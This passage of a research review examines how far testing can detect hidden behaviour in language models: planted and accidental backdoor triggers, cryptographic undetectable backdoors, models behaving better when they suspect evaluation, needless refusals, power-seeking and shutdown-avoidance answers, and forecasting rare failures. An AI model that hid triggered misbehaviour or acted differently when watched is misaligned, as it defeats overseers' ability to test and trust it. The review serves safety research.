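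The attacker's choice of data matters more. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, many agents learned to misbehave regardless of the date, some at rates of 10% or more. Only 7 of 27 such agents with a working backdoor misbehaved at a rate of 2% or less without the trigger date, compared with 31 of 36 when the benign examples were at least as numerous. Sampling may therefore expose a careless attacker's backdoor, but a clean sample doesn't rule out a careful attacker. Trying strings that resemble the trigger doesn't necessarily help either. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with language switching and harmful requests, such strings seldom set off the behaviour.

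### Conditional behaviour that nobody planted

Almost all of this evidence comes from models, usually small ones, in which researchers planted behaviours that are easy to count. These experiments show what training can hide in a model, but they don't estimate how many models in use have hidden behaviours. They are useful for checking testing methods because the researchers know what they planted. If a method finds nothing wrong with one of these models, they know it has failed, which they could never know for a model of unknown history. There is also now good evidence that training can create triggers by accident.

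The behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found is partway between planted and accidental. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may begin to misbehave much more widely. Developers have proposed mixing in good examples as a cure. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it general questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. The researchers had supplied the bad examples but had not paired a trigger with the general misbehaviour, and the model learned one from the format of the training data.

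In another experiment, the bad examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the good ones were harmless recipes without fish. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20% bad recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Another proposed fix, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model doesn't adopt it generally. It worked well on the Hitler data as long as the system prompt was empty. Even with the odd format present, most of the models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% without inoculation prompting. Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%. The rate was also substantial, though it varied a lot between training runs, under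 the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which a developer might add as a safeguard.

Commercial models also have conditional quirks. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary requests that draw the wrong kind of response. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request for PHP code, apparently because the function names mentioned invoices and vouchers. They propose that developers assemble training data from separate collections, each with its own style, and the model learns to associate each style with the behaviour in that collection. For Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, the researchers traced many of the failures to particular patterns in that data.

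These failures persisted when Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts 20 ways and drew 100 answers to each version, with failure rates still generally in the tens of percent. How often the failures occur in ordinary use is unknown, because the search selected prompts that caused them. For example, all 75 final prompts in the search for needless refusals triggered them in Sonnet 4.5, but this is little evidence of how often it refuses the average user.

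For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, 50 coding tasks under 121 different system prompts and sampled five answers to each combination. Without any trigger words, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. This rose to 27.2% when the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on the tasks. A language model graded the programs, and it agreed with a human about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 cases.

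The Tibet figure is based on 250 answers. If the baseline is too, chance would produce one or two increases of that size among 121 system prompts. Stronger evidence is that mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, which are also politically sensitive in China, led to significantly less secure code. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, whereas Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have given those names negative associations that affected its code.

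This trigger raises the rate of a behaviour that is already common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, a tester needs about 400 answers with the trigger and 400 without. In a general sample where one prompt in 10,000 mentioned Tibet, the overall rate would rise only from 19% to 19.0008%. But a company based in Tibet could have the trigger in the system prompt of every request, and an average over all users would hide the higher rate in its answers.

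None of these accidental cases is both as rare and as reliable as the planted ones. Their triggers are common features of prompts, and the behaviour often occurs only some of the time. A rare accidental trigger would probably go unnoticed for the reasons already given, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that there are none.

### Behaviour that depends on whether the situation looks like a test

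The most awkward condition for a tester is whether a prompt looks like a test. If a model behaves better on prompts that look like evaluations, then prompts that look real trigger its worse behaviour. Such a trigger would be rare in testing and nearly universal in use, as in Kaur's hypothetical case.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely on hazardous tasks in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others.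 This is a correlation, and the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. *SayDo* doesn't claim a systematic effect. In one episode, the model noted that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where it ought to refuse, but went ahead anyway.

Other results are weaker. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In one study, by Knecht and colleagues, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. In work by Abdelnabi and Salem, the direction of the effect differed between models. It seems that some models behave differently when they appear to detect a test, but no single correction would convert the rate of a behaviour in tests into its rate in deployment.

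Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to find out which tests it has recognised. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six open models. The models' internal activity distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance, but at least 93.9% of their answers to test prompts gave no sign of this distinction.

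Tests also differ greatly in how recognisable they are. Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation. With no system prompt, the symbol appeared on 90.8% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. It also appeared on 7.7% of real conversations from WildChat. These percentages won't carry over to other models, because this one was specially trained and relied on conspicuous cues. But the results suggest that exam-style questions are much easier to recognise than harmful requests, which resemble things people ask in real use.

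A test can still be useful when it contains a cue that makes the model suspect it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes cues that come from the task itself, such as unusually high stakes, from other features of the scenario. If the same tasks occur in deployment, the model should be just as suspicious there, so the test remains a reasonable guide to its behaviour. But models probably aren't yet deployed in many of the high-stakes tasks that worry testers most, so a model has good reason to think such a task is a test. Once companies use models for these tasks, a later model may have learned from its training data that they can be real, and good behaviour that depended on the suspicion could disappear.

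## Can a tester with query access escape the limit by choosing its questions?

Random sampling misses a rare trigger because the trigger seldom turns up in the sample. Testers who choose their own questions can read the answers so far, form a suspicion and follow it up. This helps only if the answers to ordinary prompts contain some clue about the trigger, and it is possible to build models whose answers contain none.

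### Two models that differ only on the trigger

Suppose there are two coding models. The safe model always writes sound code. The backdoored model gives the same answers except on trigger prompts, where it always writes flawed code. Trigger prompts make up a fraction e of the prompt distribution. Someone picks a model by tossing a fair coin. A tester sends it m random prompts and then must say which model it is.

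If none of the m prompts contains the trigger, both models produce the same transcript and the tester can only guess. Let q be the chance that at least one prompt contains the trigger. In that case the tester can at best be certain of the right answer, so the overall accuracy is at most

q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

Since q = 1 − (1 − e)^m, which is never more than m·e, the accuracy is at most (1 + m·e)/2. With 10,000 prompts and a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, that is 50.5%, barely better than guessing. In the running example, where one coding prompt in 10,000 gives a year after 2027, a tester with 1,000 prompts can reach at most 55%. More intelligence or computing power wouldn't help, because a tester who misses the trigger sees the same transcript from either model. The argument also covers answers sampled at random, provided the two models have the same answer probabilities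 on every prompt without the trigger.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the same pair of models to limit how well a tester can estimate harm in deployment. Let d be the trigger's frequency in deployment, and let L be the difference in average loss between trigger prompts and other prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever estimate the tester uses, its expected error on at least one of the two models is no smaller than

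(dL/4)(1 − e)^m.

In the running example, d is 5% in early 2028. If flawed code has a loss of 1, sound code has a loss of 0, and the true rate is either 0 or 5%, a tester with 1,000 prompts from 2026 has an expected error of at least 1.1 percentage points. A tester who ignored the data and always answered 2.5% would be off by 2.5 points.

### Choosing each question after seeing the last answer

Suppose the tester chooses every prompt, the trigger is one of N equally likely strings, and each prompt tries one of them. Until the tester hits the trigger, every answer is the one the safe model would have given, so the tester learns only that the strings tried so far are not the trigger. Up to the first hit, the tester therefore tries the same list of strings as they would have on the safe model, and a list of m strings contains the trigger with probability at most m/N.

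For the trigger of eight random tokens discussed in the previous section, N is about 4 × 10^37. A billion queries a day for a century would find it with probability 10^−24. A prompt of 100,000 tokens contains about 100,000 eight-token strings, so using prompts of that length raises the probability, but only to about 10^−19. An adaptive tester can do far better than a random one when the trigger is on a short list of candidates, as with calendar years.

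The argument also assumes that a partly correct trigger doesn't detectably change the model's answers. If the answers changed detectably with each correct token, starting from the first, the tester could find the tokens one at a time, with at most 8 × 50,000 = 400,000 queries. The near misses that Souly and colleagues tried seldom triggered the behaviour, but they could still have affected the answers in subtler ways.

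Srivastava's theorem about adaptive testers uses a hash function, a rule that scrambles its input, to scatter the triggers among all possible prompts. Every new prompt then has a chance e of being a trigger, whatever the tester has seen. With m queries, the chance of hitting a trigger is at most m·e, and the worst-case expected error is at least (eL/4)(1 − m·e). This bound contains e instead of d because triggers scattered without regard to what people type are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. That makes it much weaker than the bound for random questions, and in the running example it comes to about 0.002 percentage points.

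This theorem therefore doesn't show that an adaptive tester would miss a trigger that later becomes common. The simpler argument about N strings does show this, because whoever chose the string can put it in as many deployment prompts as they like.

### Triggers protected by cryptography

Anyone who sees a fixed trigger string once can copy it, which is a drawback for an attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) removes this drawback with digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message. Others can check the signature with a public key but can't forge one.

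In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds a signature check into the model, which treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the amount requested, as a possible signature. The model gives its ordinary answer unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives whatever answer the company wants. The company can then sell customers a small change to their applications that guarantees approval.

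The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. Given this assumption, no tester with a realistic amount of computing power can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. This holds for a tester who chooses each question based on earlier answers, and even for one who can read the model's weights. A tester who reads the weights might well notice the signature check but still couldn't forge a signature, even after seeing other people's signed applications.

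Under further assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that nobody can efficiently detect, even with the full weights and training data. An attacker plants these by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. But the proofs cover only two simple kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random features, and all of this work concerns classifiers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

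Srivastava also has a cryptographic result for a trigger that is almost absent in testing and present in every deployment prompt. Each prompt has two parts, and the model misbehaves when a secret function maps the second part to the first. Random prompts almost never satisfy this condition, but someone who holds the function's trapdoor, information that makes it easy to invert, can find a matching second part for any first part.

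This result is more fragile than the signature construction. A tester who could compute the secret function, for example by extracting it from the weights, could pick a second part, calculate the first part that matches it, and have a working trigger. Srivastava acknowledges this and assumes that the tester can't compute the function. In the signature construction, extracting the signature check would not let anyone forge a signature.

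### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A monitor that watches a model in use has an easier job than a tester, because the attacker eventually has to send the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function from an agreed class.
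2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction e of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender may examine the function's full description. The trigger must be drawn at random in step 2, because if attackers could choose it, they could make the two cases look the same to the defender.

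A defender with unlimited computing power loses with probability roughly proportional to e times the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no, so it measures how flexible the class is. The defender draws a small random sample of the suspect function's outputs and uses it to predict what a function in the class would output on the input in question. It repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual output.

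This method needs only the function's outputs and knowledge of the class. It works because small samples usually miss the inputs the attacker changed, so the predictions follow the original function. Rarity therefore helps this defender, although it makes the trigger harder for a tester to find.

The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters. If the VC dimension were ten billion, the guarantee would cover only triggers much rarer than one in ten billion prompts. A trigger that appears in one prompt in a million is too common for the guarantee to cover, but finding it reliably still takes three million random prompts. The general method's computing time also grows exponentially.

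Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in a reasonable time. A defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether an input reaches an unusually deep branch. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a form of program scrambling) exist. That class includes the computations of large neural networks. The theorem shows that some circuits in the class cannot be defended efficiently, but not whether ordinary training would ever produce one.

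### Models that change after an update

A tester can also face two models that agree on every prompt. In the two-model argument, e is then zero, and unlimited queries leave the tester's accuracy at exactly 50%. The hidden difference matters only if the models change, but companies often train a model further after testing it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves that two models that look identical can respond very differently to the same harmless update.

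Two models that give the same output for every input can behave differently after the same training step. Suppose each model multiplies its input by two weights. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1, because both products are 1. A training step changes each weight by an amount proportional to the other one. If the step subtracts 0.01 times the other weight, the first pair becomes 0.99 and 0.99, with a product of about 0.98. The second pair becomes 9.999 and 0, so the first model has hardly changed while the second now outputs zero for every input.

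Bakman and colleagues do the same with the matrices in a network's final layers, multiplying one by a matrix and the next by its inverse. The network still computes the same function but responds differently to training. Under mild conditions, for any update data and any forbidden answer, an attacker can find a version of the network that produces that answer after one training step on that data.

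They then tried to produce the effect in real language models, using a different technique. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to answer safely with its current weights and harmfully with the weights it would have after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The model gave safe answers to 95.4% of the requests in AdvBench, which was not used in its training, before that step and to 8.5% after it. The original Llama model gave safe answers to 97.3% after the same step.

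A step on other Alpaca instructions had almost the same effect (9.4%), but after a step on maths problems the altered model was still safe on 92.3% of requests. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. So the attacker needs a rough idea of what the next update will contain, at least if it consists of a single step.

Unlike the models in the proof, these altered models don't match the originals on every prompt, so a broad enough test might find a difference. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could train the model to pass any fixed benchmark by adding it to the training data. This is convincing for public benchmarks but less so for questions the tester keeps secret. Bakman and colleagues also say they have not shown that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility.

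### Do ordinarily trained models behave like this?

All these results concern models designed to be hard to test. Srivastava concedes that worst-case bounds don't imply that typical models have hidden triggers. The two-model argument also begins with a coin toss, which is an assumption about the tester's prior belief, not an estimate of how common backdoors are. Someone who thinks that one model in 1,000 has a one-in-a-million trigger should barely change that estimate after 10,000 clean answers, because those answers reduce the odds by only 1%.

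The results also allow a tester to measure average risk when the prompt distribution is known. The failure rates of the safe and backdoored models differ only by e. After 10,000 clean answers, the 3/n bound from earlier allows a failure rate of up to 0.03%, and both models fall within it. If deployment prompts come from the same distribution, a tester who mistakes the backdoored model for the safe one misses one bad answer in a million. The mistake is serious if the trigger becomes more common after release, or if a single bad answer would be a disaster.

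Srivastava's and Kaneko's proofs, which are in single-author preprints, deserve more caution than the others. Srivastava's bound for random questions is easy to verify because it follows from the two-model argument, but the paper has slips elsewhere. For instance, its extension to less distinctive triggers gives an adaptive bound that falls to zero in the case where, according to the text, it should match the main theorem.

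Kaneko makes the best theoretical case that ordinarily trained models are easier to deal with. Suppose an attacker installs a trigger rule by poisoning the training data, so that the model gets information about the rule only through the labels on its examples. The training process has then learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with access to the weights and equally many labelled examples could run the same process and learn it too. It follows that if no efficient process can learn a rule, poisoning can't install it. The result doesn't apply to cryptographic backdoors, because their makers edit the weights or tamper with the randomness of training.

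Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers in the training data, the models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and defenders trained on the same number of labelled lists reached 85% to 93%. A harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacked models classified 82% to 87% of their training lists correctly, but on new lists both they and the defenders were correct about half the time, no better than chance.

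This is good evidence that poisoning can't install a rule of the cryptographic kind. But Kaneko's defenders began with labelled triggers, and half of the lists in this experiment were triggers. A tester with query access has to find the first trigger. The string of eight random tokens is very easy to learn from examples, but the tester would have almost no chance of guessing it. Kaneko accepts that the theorem covers neither detecting that a backdoor exists nor finding a first trigger.

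Another reason for optimism is that real backdoors often affect a model's behaviour even without the trigger. The proofs assume that the backdoored model behaves perfectly without its trigger, but most of the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built did not. Known accidental triggers are also easier to find, since most are common features of prompts. The impossibility results therefore seem most relevant to deliberate attackers, who can choose an obscure trigger and train the model until it behaves perfectly without it.

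Deceptive alignment is harder to classify. This is the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for this. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in a looser sense. Their positive results don't carry over directly either, because the trigger would not have been drawn at random.

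### What further access would help

The limit for random questions depends on the trigger being rare in the test, so prompts from deployment are the most useful addition. Srivastava proposes combining them with a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags prompts on which the trigger is active. By Srivastava's formula, even a tester with a perfect probe needs about 990,000 deployment prompts, and as many test prompts, to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The proof also treats the whole test sample as informative about harm on trigger prompts, though the sample may contain no such prompts. If the tester can grade the model's answers to deployment prompts, the same statistical inequality requires only about 18,400 deployment prompts for the same accuracy, and no probe.

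Control over training would rule out some backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company that trains the model should prove that it ran the agreed procedure, using random numbers that the customer supplied or can trust. This works if the customer is buying only computing power, but it is much harder if the company also designs the training. Christiano and colleagues suggest giving the defender information about how the function was made. In their proof that circuits are indefensible, a defender who had the original cryptographic key could easily spot the trigger.

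Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The user adds random noise to each input and averages the model's outputs, so that small changes to the input, such as a signature, have little effect. The defence requires a reliable upper limit on how much the trigger alters an input. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a larger change that still activates the backdoor.

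Training a suspect model further is a less dependable remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that its outputs stay the same and further gradient training doesn't change it. Bakman and colleagues want evaluators to examine the weights and test how models respond to updates. A company that makes its own updates can at least repeat its tests after each one, but a developer that releases its weights can't, because customers will train the model on data the developer never sees.

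## Can failures at deployment scale be forecast from a small test set?

Sampling one answer to each prompt shows only whether that answer was clean. Two prompts can both give clean answers even if one has an elicitation probability p(x) of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in a trillion. Measuring p(x) for every prompt shows this difference and how quickly the highest value rises as prompts are added. Jones and colleagues, a team mostly from Anthropic, extrapolate that rise to deployments up to several hundred times larger than the test set.

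### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

The method, which assumes the same prompt distribution in testing and deployment, has five steps:

1. Measure p(x) for each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each p(x) to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability S(ψ) of each, which is the chance that a random prompt scores higher. In a set of 1,000 prompts, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
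4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to those ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

The double logarithm in step 2 converts probabilities between 0 and 1 into scores that can be any real number. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, a probability of one half has a score of 0.37, and the score grows without limit as p(x) approaches 1. The forecast therefore stays between 0 and 1 however far the tester extends the line.

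The formula for step 5 follows from the line. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so log S(Q(n)) = −log n. Putting this into the line gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues print log n − b where this derivation has log n + b, which looks like a slip. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the formula with the plus sign. Converting back to a probability gives

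−log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a),

so −log p falls as a power of n. If the probability is 10^(−k), each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent k by the same fraction.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have p(x) of at least 10^−6 and the riskiest 0.1% have p(x) of at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it falls next to 2.67, which gives a forecast of about 0.002 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts. The forecast is 0.017 for 100,000 prompts and 0.065 for a million. A tester who had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures.

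The same example confirms that the plus sign is correct. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. With these values, the formula gives the correct 0.002 at 10,000 prompts, whereas using a minus sign would give 0.994.

### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, justifies the line. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approximately follows a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution.

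For a Gumbel distribution, the chance that the maximum is below ψ is exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. When ψ is large, the chance of exceeding ψ is close to e^(−(ψ−μ)/β). The logarithm of this approximation is linear in ψ, with the slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β used in step 4.

The theorem doesn't determine which family a model's scores belong to. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of training. As developers train a language model for longer, its average loss (−log of the probability it gives to the correct text) falls roughly as a power of the computing used. Drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for that prompt might fall as a power of the number of prompts. This analogy is a reasonable motivation but far from a proof, so the case for the method depends on how accurate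 its forecasts are.

Assuming a straight line is also stronger than assuming a Gumbel limit. The normal distribution has a Gumbel limit, but its log survival curve bends downwards. As Schwarzer and Niekum explain, the forecast works only if the curve stays nearly straight all the way to the deployment size. The forecast is too high if the scores thin out faster than the line implies, and too low if they thin out more slowly.

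### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the same line. One is worst-query risk, the highest p(x) among the n deployment prompts. Its forecast is the value of p(x) that one prompt in n exceeds, which is 0.065 for a million prompts in the example.

Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Its forecast is 1/n′, where n′ is the deployment size at which the line reaches τ. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would have a p(x) above 0.1, and one in 2.4 billion would exceed 0.5. With a high threshold, the measure counts rare prompts that often trigger the behaviour but leaves out prompts that trigger it only occasionally.

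Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂)) … (1 − p(xₙ)).

Jones and colleagues compute the aggregate risk by simulating n random prompts, taking each prompt's probability of a bad answer from the test set or, for the rarest prompts, from the fitted line. This calculation fully counts bad answers that a prompt produces only rarely. If the line in the example also described the more common prompts, the aggregate risk over a million prompts would be nearly three in four, although even the riskiest prompt would typically produce a bad answer only about one time in 15.

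### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful instructions. Jones and colleagues split these queries into test and deployment sets to compare each forecast with the actual result. They forecast worst-query risk for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had made them.

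In most of these experiments, p(x) was the probability that the target model would give one particular sentence containing the harmful information. A tester can calculate this in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. This requires access to the token probabilities, not just the ability to query the model, and the result excludes every other wording of the same instructions. The sentence probabilities were usually tiny, so for behaviour frequency the researchers used the larger probability of the sentence's key word, given the query and the words before it.

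They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores ψ and extrapolates from its mean and standard deviation. A normal distribution also has a Gumbel limit, so the comparison tests the Gumbel assumption less than it tests whether fitting the ten highest scores works better than fitting all of them.

The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, with the equivalent factor in brackets. Jones and colleagues call their method the Gumbel-tail method.

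| Behaviour and measure | Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 (47) | 2.4 (235) |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | – | 0.80 (6) | 3.66 (4,500) |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 (19) | 2.5 (333) |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 (1.1) | 0.12 (1.3) |
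| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | – | 1.05 (11) | 4.10 (12,500) |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better, especially for behaviour frequency. Jones and colleagues forecast frequency only when fewer than one in m prompts exceeded the threshold, so the test set usually contained no such prompt. The method's forecasts for the worst misuse query were still off by an average factor of 47, which is a large error.

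Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of their misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the truth, as did 72% of their misuse forecasts of worst-query risk across all combinations of test and deployment size. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer with a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to, because the method gives no margin of error.

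The accuracy of a forecast depends on the size of the test set as well as the distance of the extrapolation. Forecasting from 100 prompts to 10,000 gave an average error of 2.2 orders of magnitude, whereas forecasting from 1,000 to 90,000 gave 1.2. Jones and colleagues suspect that a larger set is more likely to reach the true tail. The ten highest-scoring prompts in a set of 100 are its top tenth, and may still be fairly ordinary.

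The direction of the errors matters too, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. For the worst misuse query, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecasts 72% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the Gumbel-tail method tends to forecast too high even when the tail is perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 event, but the true rarity of that score, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 1,800, so the fitted line climbs too fast. When the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast matches the worst score expected from a deployment 4.6 times that size. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias.

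### Forecasts with query access only

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that a tester with query access could repeat. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the key word. For substances where fewer than ten queries had produced the key word, they sampled 500 answers per query. They included only substances for which every query in an initial set of 100 had an elicitation probability below one half, because a developer would have little need for a forecast for the others.

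The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 1,000 to 10,000 queries, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. When the worst test query was below 0.5 and the worst deployment query was above it, the forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of cases. The researchers could not fit the log-normal baseline because too many queries had no hits.

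This is the most realistic of the misuse experiments, but it also needs the most sampling. With 1,000 test queries and 100 answers to each, it takes 100,000 answers to forecast a deployment that would produce at most 10,000. The forecast would save effort only at larger scales, where nobody has checked it. With only 100 answers to a query, an elicitation probability far below 1% will usually be estimated as zero, so the tester needs at least ten queries that are already fairly risky.

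Jones and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the sampling needed. A tester could stop sampling early from queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, or could estimate p(x) by importance sampling. Angell and colleagues later developed an importance-sampling method, but it requires the model's weights.

### Misaligned actions

The second set of experiments studied misaligned behaviour that could arise without a malicious user. Developers often specialise a model with a system prompt, and some system prompts might make it more inclined to seek power or resist being switched off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as medicine and sales, with varied tones and levels of detail. Jones and colleagues combined them with 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying important data, such as the model's own weights,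 to an outside location. Here p(x) was the probability that the same model would choose the misaligned option under system prompt x.

The error for worst-query risk was only 0.06 orders of magnitude, but the task was easier because many of these probabilities were already large. A probability of 0.3 can rise by only about half an order of magnitude before it reaches 1. On questions where no test prompt had reached 0.5, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well.

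Behaviour frequency, the share of system prompts under which the model would prefer the misaligned answer, was harder to forecast. The forecasts used sets in which no system prompt had that effect, and they were off by a factor of 11 on average. They are still useful when the alternative is an estimate of zero, but Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to short synthetic questions may not match what it does in open-ended use.

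### Choosing where to spend a search budget

A forecast can also help a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, choose which model should write its attack prompts when it is looking for the worst one. A cheap model can write more prompts for the same budget, but a better model, which costs 10 to 100 times as much, writes stronger ones. Jones and colleagues took between 100 and 1,000 prompts each from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, forecast the worst-query risk if the whole budget were spent on either model, and picked the model with the higher forecast.

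The forecasts picked the correct model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often correct. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true difference between the models exceeded two orders of magnitude. The forecasts again tended to be too high, especially at greater distances. The gain over always choosing the same model is modest, but using the forecasts to choose takes little effort, and a wrong pick matters least when the two models are close.

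### How far the line can be trusted

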